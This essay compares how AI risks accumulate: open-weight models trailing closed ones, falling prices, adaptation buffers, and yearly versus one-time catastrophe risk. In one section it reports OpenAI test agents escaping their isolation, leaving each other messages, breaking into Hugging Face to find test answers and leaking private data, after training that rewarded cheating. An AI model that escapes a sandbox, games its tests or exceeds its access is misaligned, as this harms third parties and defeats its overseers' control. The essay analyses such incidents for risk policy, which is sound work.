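The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, and users send it requests. The developer can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and switch the model off. Developers permanently lose these options when they release the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 post by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). People can pass copies on and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. Carbon dioxide is easier to take back in one respect, because a machine can filter it from the air no matter where it was emitted. Deleting a released model would require finding every copy.

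The same permanence makes open models useful. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and no supplier can change or discontinue it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also requires access to weights.

DeepSeek-R1 shows how quickly copies and adaptations spread. The Chinese company DeepSeek published it on 20 January 2025, along with six smaller models trained on its output, under a licence that lets anyone change it and sell the result. A week later Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, the website where most developers share models, counted more than 500 derivative models there, with 2.5 million downloads in total. At the end of January, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. The order had no effect on the files people had already downloaded.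 In February the American company Perplexity published a version retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. DeepSeek released an improved R1 in May, but the January version and its derivatives remained available.

### How far open models trail closed ones

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best models of any kind on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Epoch AI calculated the lag for each day by finding the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model.

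"Not clearly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test scores, and treated an open model as level with an older one if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the open model's central score has to be higher, the average lag grows to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), which scored 153.5. On central scores, K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind at release.

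The true lag is probably longer than four months. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones. Closed developers also do not always release their best models. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Other measures give lags of similar size. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2, published by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found a much longer lag on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, where open models took more than a year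 to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 came out only four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but did not fully catch up with it.

AISI compared models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks. One attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks and they contain no defenders.

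AISI's estimate that open models lag by four to seven months in hacking is shorter than the six to ten months it measured for those released between January and September 2025. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag grew slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026. Both trends can be real, since hacking is only one of many abilities.

### The falling price of a fixed ability

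The price of the cheapest model with a particular ability affects how many people can use that ability. Companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word on average. In 2025 Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching set scores on six tests. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024 Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, scored higher on a set of PhD-level science questions for $0.12 per million. Epoch AI estimated that the price of that level of performance fell 40-fold a year, and that prices for other levels fell from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest declines were the most recent, and Epoch AI was less sure that they would last.

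*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running a whole test, because newer models often use many more tokens to reach an answer. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline, using a price index for the whole market that adjusts for ability as statisticians adjust computer prices for speed. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. Half of the change came in February and September 2025, when new models arrived, including DeepSeek-R1 in February. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu also could not establish that the price per completed task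 had fallen, although the task data were too thin to test the larger estimates.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | What $1,000 of use would cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 40% | about $220 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | $1 to $8 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 13-fold | under 50 cents |
| Epoch AI, 2025, for GPT-4's level in science | 40-fold | under 2 cents |

The last column assumes that each rate continues for three years, which is uncertain. The estimates also cover different periods and measure different things. Zhu's index suits measuring inflation because it includes the many customers who don't buy the cheapest model. The cheapest option matters more for the spread of a dangerous ability, so the larger estimates are more relevant there. All the estimates depend on test scores, and some models may have been trained on the test questions. When Zhu left out six suspect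 tests, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated price decline became much slower under two of his three methods.

The developer of a closed model controls who uses it, even when the price is low. Open models are cheap too. One long attack on a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

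### More people catch up while the leaders move on

Training also gets cheaper. For example, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, including for those who already spend the most. Large developers therefore tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and keep their lead while older abilities spread.

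At the growth rates for chips and algorithms given earlier for the computing overhang, the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about 3.7-fold a year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $27 million a year from now.

| Training budget | Wait until it buys today's $100 million model |
|---|---|
| $100 million | none |
| $10 million | 1.7 years |
| $1 million | 3.5 years |
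| $100,000 | 5.2 years |

By the time a group with $100,000 can train the model, the leader's $100 million buys the equivalent of a training run a thousand times larger. If anyone publishes the weights of a model at that level, every wait in the table drops to zero, and people need only enough computing power to run it.

Leading developers have also been raising their budgets, which widens their advantage. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most advanced models on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any given level of performance fell. The newest abilities are therefore expensive to train and, at first, to use.

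The lead can shrink where better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a larger budget now barely improves them. If a dangerous ability has a similar ceiling, followers will reach it and the leaders will have no better model to defend with, though Pilz and colleagues note that the leaders could still run many more copies.

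### The highest level counts, not the number of models

Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the warming, but a hundredth open model that can do only what the other ninety-nine can do adds little danger. The harm from carbon dioxide follows a sum, while the danger from open models is closer to following a maximum:

carbon dioxide: total = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

open models: level = the highest of a₁, a₂, …, aₙ

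Each e is an amount emitted, and each a is the ability of one published model. Five open models from Epoch AI's index illustrate the second line.

| Open model | Published | Score | Highest open score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 22 December 2025 | 144.6 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 148.2 |
| GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | 146.6 | 148.2 |
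| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 151.6 |

GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 did not raise the maximum overall score among open-weight models. The differences between models' scores are smaller than the uncertainty in those scores. A model with a lower overall score may still be the best open model at a particular skill, so in practice each dangerous ability has its own maximum.

Most increases in the maximum capability of open models probably matter little, but a few may matter a great deal. AISI sorts its short hacking tasks by the experience they usually require, from a technical background with little security knowledge to more than ten years as a security specialist. Only the first open model that lets a beginner do a specialist's work crosses that threshold.

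For this reason nobody can draw up a budget for open models. Each country's emissions use up part of a carbon budget, but the first developer to publish a model at a given capability level uses up the whole allowance for that level, and later developers use none. Germany could not excuse its emissions by saying they were only 2% of the world total, but a developer has a much better excuse in saying that an equivalent model is already available.

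Researchers who study open models define marginal risk as the danger with a release minus the danger without it, given everything else that is available. This is the right comparison for a single release, but it can mislead over a series of them. If each developer shows that its model is only slightly better than the last open one, ten releases can together cross a threshold that none would have crossed alone. A regulator can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as what was available two years before.

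The number of models matters somewhat even when they are equally capable. A cheaper model gives more people access, and one that runs on a laptop reaches people whom a cloud provider would turn away. The most capable model determines what a malicious person can do, but the amount of harm also depends on how many such people try.

### Weights last, but their harmful uses may not

The decay rate of published weights is effectively zero, but an open model that can break into today's computers does less harm once people have repaired the flaws it exploits. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. It recommends adaptation partly because limits on development and diffusion become less feasible as the number of advanced developers grows.

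Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, calls the time available for this an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when the ability is widely available. For hacking, she suggests helping power companies and similar operators improve their security, and building the best models into defensive software. For biology, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

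The danger then depends on how the buffer compares with the time defenders need:

exposed time = time defenders need − length of the buffer

If defenders need 12 months and open models arrive after 5, people are exposed for 7 months. Delaying the open release by 6 months cuts the exposure to 1 month. If defenders need ten years, the same delay leaves more than nine years of exposure. If no defence is possible, the exposure never ends, which is the case most like warming from carbon dioxide.

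Biology may be close to that last case. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. Defenders have better prospects in computer security, because a fix can be copied as easily as an attack.

A software patch protects only the computers on which people install it. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that it had apparently stolen from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a patch for the most important flaw a month earlier. In May the WannaCry attack used one of the tools to infect more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals, mostly because their owners had not installed the patch. The tool has since lost much of its value, but only as fast as people updated or replaced their machines.

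The buffer for hacking has been under strain since April 2026, when two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest jumps in ability that AISI has seen. If open models followed four to seven months later, they would have reached that level between August and November. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported in June that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, put the lag at perhaps five to seven months. AISI cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open models will repeat the April jump. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights were due out at the end of July, was a first test. The Decoder reports that British and American government evaluators found it the strongest open model at offensive hacking but still far behind the leading American models.

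AISI's measurements show how long defenders have, but not how much they get done in that time. British officials have urged organisations to improve basic security and use AI in their defence, but the WannaCry case is a reason not to assume that organisations will do so within five months.

### Limits before release, or better defences?

People who want limits before release argue that a mistaken release is permanent, whereas testing a model for a few more months only postpones its benefits. Pilz and colleagues advise developers to give trusted researchers controlled access to the weights of advanced models instead of publishing them. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, expect that restricting access to some capabilities will become increasingly necessary as systems improve.

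Their opponents doubt that restrictions can last without becoming too burdensome. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University points out that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They were enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such lasting bottleneck. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough, so that inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land. The International Center for Law & Economics also thinks that, as open models mature, hardening systems against misuse matters more than keeping AI from adversaries.

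Open models can also help with the hardening. A small company can use one to check its software for weaknesses without revealing them to an outside firm. This benefit is largest when attackers already have equally good models, because withholding another would then mainly disadvantage defenders.

Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, warns that licensing with unknown standards and contested legal authority might reward good relations with the government more than safety. It still considers some form of government review likely to be necessary.

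The two sides disagree less about timing than they appear to. Toner opposes trying to stop the spread indefinitely, but she supports the present practice of keeping new abilities private at first and releasing open equivalents months or years later. The case for limits is strongest for the first open model past a dangerous threshold, and only while defenders use the delay to prepare. That case mostly disappears once several equivalent models are public.

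A national rule would also not cover many important models. Chinese companies published all five models in the table of open scores, so a US or British licensing rule would not have bound their developers. Western developers could still decide how early their own models' abilities become public, and they could protect their weights from theft, which would spread a model that nobody had decided to publish.

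### Open-weight models and the four questions

The danger from open-weight models depends on how capable the best freely available model is and how many people misuse it. If all developers stopped publishing weights tomorrow, that capability would stop rising but would not fall.

A new open-weight model raises the level of risk only if it can do something harmful that no earlier open model could, or if it makes an existing harmful ability available to more people.

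Released weights do not degrade, and nobody can recall all the copies. They can become less useful for causing harm as people patch software, screen DNA orders and prepare for attacks. That may take months for some kinds of hacking and much longer for biological weapons, if it happens at all.

The danger can grow even when nobody publishes a new model. Cheaper chips let more people run the models already released, and Toner warns that new techniques could suddenly make those models much better at hacking. Developers also act separately, so if one holds back its model, defenders gain time only until another publishes an equally capable one.

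## AI accidents and one-time dangers: risk per year and risk per step

Nobody can recall published weights, but developers keep most of the strongest models on their own computers and can switch them off. Harm that depends on a running system should stop when the system does. In that case, a year without safeguards would resemble a year of uncut methane emissions, which do most of their damage within a few decades. In July 2026 OpenAI had to stop some of its systems after they broke into another company's computers. By its account, this ended some of the harm but not all of it.

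### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as separate agents, with fewer safeguards than its public products have, on computers it believed it had cut off from the internet. The agents got around the isolation and left one another messages on a shared internal system. Starting on 10 July, they broke into Hugging Face, largely to find answers to their test questions. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was responsible for most of the intrusion.

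OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July. They began stopping the test runs that day, connected them to the break-in the next day, and later locked away the research model's weights. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled the login details involved when OpenAI asked it to.

Some effects of the attack remained after it ended. The agents had obtained a limited amount of private data, and some agents had copied private test material into a public dataset, where other people could have saved it. Both companies had to cancel login details that the agents had exposed.

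The training methods behind the behaviour also remained, and they could produce the same behaviour in the next model even if this one's weights are locked away. OpenAI found that one training run had reinforced elaborate forms of cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing the limits of the system, and that this run had contributed to the research model. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded alignment (getting a model to pursue what its designers intend) had failed as much as security had.

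An earlier clean-up had failed for a similar reason. After an outage in early July, staff rebuilt the shared system, which also wiped the agents' messages. According to OpenAI's timeline, the rebuilt system and the agents' new message board both date from 8 July.

Much of the danger depended on how OpenAI ran the models. In a later test, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software it has in ChatGPT. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but that estimate benefits from hindsight because the company improved its monitors after studying the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs at the time or failed to act on them.

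Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The account of what happened in training therefore rests largely on OpenAI's own word. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outside researchers investigate whether such behaviour comes from particular training runs and whether the planned fixes would remove the cause.

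A fault in a widely used AI product can affect many people before it is fixed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the new version flattered users and encouraged doubtful ideas. The withdrawal stopped the flattery but did not undo the consequences for anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

### A danger for each year

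EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines a state risk as one that comes from being in a particular situation, so it grows with the time people spend there. For example, an asteroid is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because it has an extra year in which to do so. A transition risk comes from moving into a new situation, and people face it once, however long they wait beforehand. Bostrom made the distinction in *Superintelligence*, where he called the second kind a "step risk", and the philosopher Toby Ord called it a "transition risk" in his 2020 book *The Precipice*.

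The break-in resulted from something like a state risk. OpenAI was running capable agents under weak safeguards, and each week they ran was another chance for an accident.

Suppose such a situation carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year. The chance of getting through ten years is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of catastrophe.

| Years in the situation | Chance that the catastrophe has happened | Share added by the last year |
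|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.9 points |
| 11 | 10.5% | 0.9 points |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.6 points |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.4 points |

If the risk is 1% a year, an eleventh year adds 0.9 percentage points to the total instead of a full 1, because it matters only if the first ten years have passed safely. Ten years of carbon dioxide emissions leave ten years' worth of warming behind, but after ten safe years of running a 1% risk, the risk in the next year is still 1%. Bringing in safeguards a year late therefore adds only one year's risk.

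The loss can still be permanent. If an accident has a 1% chance of happening each year and would take five years to repair, the expected loss from a year of exposure is 0.05 years. If it would destroy a future that would have lasted a thousand years, the expected loss is ten years, or 200 times as much, even though the yearly danger is the same and ends equally quickly once people act.

Measured from the start, the chance that the catastrophe has happened never falls, like a stock with no decay. Nothing people do after the tenth year can lower the 9.6% chance that it happens by then. In this sense, delaying a safeguard does lasting damage. But those who survive the ten years inherit no extra danger from the delay, whereas everyone inherits the extra carbon dioxide from a delay in cutting emissions.

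In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Ord explained that people cannot manage such dangers by trial and error because after an existential catastrophe "we won't have a next time". He also pointed out that accurately estimating a 1% chance might take a thousand trials with about ten failures. Nobody has that evidence about AI, so the percentages in this section illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of the real danger.

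Lessons from smaller accidents can lower the yearly danger. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the independent investigators of the July break-in called it a major warning shot and added that it might be the last. If models improve faster than safeguards, the yearly danger rises, and each year of delay in adding a safeguard adds more risk than the year before.

### Hurry through, or stop early?

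Two economic models centre on a yearly danger and lead to different advice. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, the danger depends on how advanced technology is. Faster progress shortens the time people spend at each dangerous level. It also makes them richer sooner, and richer societies are willing to give up more for safety, so the yearly danger may rise for a while and then fall. Bostrom describes an early version of the model, in which the world is in a "time of perils", when it can build technology that could end civilisation but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection.

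Suppose that getting through this period takes 20 years, with a 1% risk each year. The total risk is then 18.2%. Getting through in half the time cuts it to 9.6%, but if hurrying also doubles the yearly risk to 2%, the total over ten years is 18.3%, about the same as before. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that acceleration can raise the total risk if it adds enough risk directly, or if policy fails badly enough. For AI, this is the main point in dispute. Developers in a hurry may skip tests, as the missed warnings before the break-in suggest, and we can't use a model of general technological progress to estimate how much risk that adds.

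In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Switching it off ends both the growth and the danger. Another year of AI therefore raises all later consumption by 10% and lowers the chance of being alive to enjoy it by 1%. The extra year is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times what they consume in a year.

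Jones starts by valuing a year of life at six times yearly consumption. As people get richer, further consumption adds less to their lives, so they value staying alive more highly relative to consumption. How long they should run the AI depends on how quickly that relative value rises.

| What each doubling of consumption adds to well-being | Years to run the AI | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction |
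|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the doubling before | 40 | 55 times the start | 33% |
| Half as much as the doubling before | 4.5 | 1.6 times the start | 4% |

A modest change in people's attitude to wealth cuts the best length of time to run the AI from 40 years to less than five. I would not take either number as advice, because economists disagree about which attitude is more realistic. The model is more useful for showing that even people who gain enormously from AI may want to stop using it long before it stops being profitable. If the AI also prevents ordinary deaths, they will accept much more danger.

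In Jones's model, AI risk is purely a flow, because switching AI off removes the danger completely. Stopping would work less well if the danger came from published weights or from an economy that could no longer function without AI.

### A danger run once

Now suppose that the danger lies in a single event, such as the launch of a superintelligence, and that launching today has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Waiting one year or fifty doesn't add to that 10%. Waiting does harm only because other dangers continue in the meantime, and it helps only if people use the time to make the launch safer.

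Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares the two effects. He assumes that a successful superintelligence protects humanity against its other dangers, such as engineered diseases and nuclear war, so waiting leaves people exposed to them for longer. If a year's preparation cuts the launch danger from 10% to 9% while the other dangers cost 1%, the chance of coming through changes from 90% to

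0.99 × 0.91 = 90.1%

which is roughly break-even. The table continues the calculation, with each year of preparation cutting the launch danger by a tenth of what is left.

| Years of waiting | Launch danger | Chance of coming through, other dangers 1% a year | Chance of coming through, other dangers 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 90.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 90.1% | 91.7% |
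| 5 | 5.9% | 89.5% | 93.6% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 87.3% | 95.6% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 80.8% | 96.8% |

With other dangers at 1% a year, a wait of a year or two makes almost no difference and a wait of twenty years is a bad mistake. With other dangers at 0.1%, even twenty years is worthwhile. Binder's rule is to wait as long as a year's preparation raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger percentage than the other dangers take away. When preparation reduces the launch danger at a steady rate, the best moment to launch is when

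launch danger = b ÷ (b + s)

where b is the yearly danger from everything else and s is the rate at which preparation cuts the launch danger, about 10.5% when the danger falls by a tenth each year. At b = 0.1%, people should wait until the launch danger has fallen to about 1%.

So unless the other dangers fade towards zero, humanity should launch superintelligence eventually, however slow the preparation. That conclusion depends on superintelligence being the only way to remove the other dangers. If people can lower them in other ways, for example by preparing for pandemics or reducing nuclear arsenals, waiting becomes less dangerous.

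The formula also shows why decision-makers may launch too early. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction will launch once the danger falls to about 9%, while humanity as a whole, facing a 0.1% yearly chance, should wait until it falls to about 1%. If researchers publish a safety method that lowers the launch danger from 12% to 8%, the government will launch when it would otherwise have waited. Binder calls this a risk compensation effect and concludes that spreading safety methods may not always make the world safer. This is a reason to tie safety methods to rules about their use, but hardly a reason to stop developing them.

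People disagree about the size of b. *Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, says that he judged the state risks of a world without AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI itself. It also gives a counter-argument based on the "Great Filter", the idea that something must stop most civilisations before they spread through space, since we see no sign of them. A runaway AI is a poor candidate for the filter because it would probably spread and be visible itself, so other dangers may be larger than they look. This argument is very indirect, and I wouldn't shorten a wait by much because of it.

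### Whose survival counts?

Bostrom's 2026 paper uses nearly the same mathematics with a much larger b. Because it counts only people now alive, b is their yearly danger of dying from any cause, about 1 in 40, or 2.5%. Bostrom compares them to a heart patient who may choose risky surgery because the illness carries a small danger every day that adds up. In his simplest model with safety progress, the best moment to launch is when

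launch danger = (b − a) ÷ (b + s)

where a is the much smaller yearly danger of dying after a successful launch, about 0.07%. If preparation cuts the launch danger by 10% a year, that moment comes at 18.6%.

| Which danger waiting prolongs | Yearly size | Launch when the danger has fallen to | Wait if it starts at 10% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, low estimate | 0.1% | 0.9% | 22 years | 38 years |
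| Human extinction, high estimate | 1% | 8.7% | 1.4 years | 17 years |
| Deaths of people now alive | 2.5% | 18.6% | None | 9.4 years |

Most of the disagreement about timing is over which of these rows to use. The deaths that Bostrom counts do not threaten humanity's survival, because children replace those who die, but they are a total loss for the people who die. Bostrom says that he left out the extinction-minimising perspective and that a full judgement would have to include it.

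Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected on LessWrong that existing people care about more than their remaining years. They want their children to live happily and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but answered that his paper works out one moral view, which he would not endorse as the whole truth, and that governments already put far more weight on their present citizens than on distant generations. This reply defends the exercise but makes its results a weaker guide to policy, since a reader who shares the preferences Kulveit describes has to move at least part of the way up the table. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for racing towards superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

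Bostrom's more detailed models place the delay after developers have built an AI that is ready to become a superintelligence. Before then, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterward, they can test the AI directly and use its abilities in their own work, so he expects rapid progress in the first weeks or months, then slower progress, and eventually very little. He therefore advises developing quickly and then pausing briefly before full use, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that pausing too early may make people less willing to pause later, or shift the work to less careful countries.

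But the advice assumes that people decide whether to launch a dangerous system after building it, and that they keep control of it until then. The July break-in happened during the developer's own tests, before release. If a much more capable system escaped during testing, the pause before launch would come too late, and part of the transition risk would arise during the development that Bostrom wants to speed up.

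In a September 2026 essay, which his November announcement followed up, Amodei argued for gaining a year or two. The value of that time depends mostly on how fast safety work progresses. If it cuts a 20% danger by a tenth each year, two years reduce the danger to about 16%. If it halves the danger each year, two years reduce it to 5%. Counting only people now alive, Bostrom's tables give a best wait of 8 months in the slower case and 2.6 years in the faster one. By those numbers, Amodei's two years would be too long in the slower case and slightly too short in the faster one, so his position and Bostrom's are closer than their slogans suggest. Someone who also counts future generations would want more than two years in both cases.

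### Dependence and lost control

The arithmetic so far treats each year's danger as independent of what people did in earlier years. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that this leaves out an important route to disaster. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society over years. For example, manipulation erodes trust, automated attacks damage infrastructure, and job losses unsettle politics. An ordinary shock that a healthy society would have survived then causes a collapse.

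*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradual process in which people could lose influence without any AI seeking power. Governments, companies and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over those roles, institutions lose a practical reason to respond to human wishes. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue, which need little tax from their citizens and often give them less say.

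If they are right, some AI risk does behave like a stock, because each year of delay raises the danger in all later years. Suppose each year of growing dependence adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of catastrophe, so that it is 0.2% in the first year and 2% in the tenth. The chance of catastrophe over the ten years is then 10.5%, close to the 9.6% from the steady 1% danger. But the eleventh year adds 2 points to the total, compared with 0.9 under the steady danger. If people then stop becoming more dependent but cannot undo the dependence they have, the yearly chance stays at 2.2%.

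This harm therefore follows the total, not the current rate, provided that dependence persists when the systems stop. Some small-scale evidence suggests that it can. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies that doctors in four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it for other examinations. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. Because the study was observational, something else may have caused the drop. Losing some skill in spotting growths is also very far from losing control of a government, and nobody has measured the larger process.

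The separate harms do not simply add up like tonnes of carbon dioxide, and together they may do more damage than their sum. A country whose companies need few workers collects less tax from wages. If it also has an automated army and police, its government has less to fear from citizens who object. Either change alone leaves people with some influence, but both together may leave them with very little. Kulveit and colleagues stress this kind of reinforcement between the economy, culture and the state. It rules out a budget, because the effect of one more automated office on human control depends on what people have already handed over.

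Dependence seldom fades by itself, but it can be reversed. A company can hire and train people again, and a hospital can make its doctors practise without AI for part of each month. Rebuilding skills takes longer once experienced staff have retired, because nobody is left to teach the rest. Lost political control is harder to recover than lost skill, because people would need the influence over their institutions that they have lost. Kasirzadeh's version allows more repair, at least until the shock comes, because a society can strengthen its infrastructure and support people who lose their jobs while the harms are still small.

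Dependence on AI also grows during a delay, without any accident to warn people. If a rival cuts its costs with AI, a company that holds back may lose its customers, so one company's caution does little to slow the overall growth. A pause in training new models would not stop it either, because companies could keep replacing staff with the models they already have.
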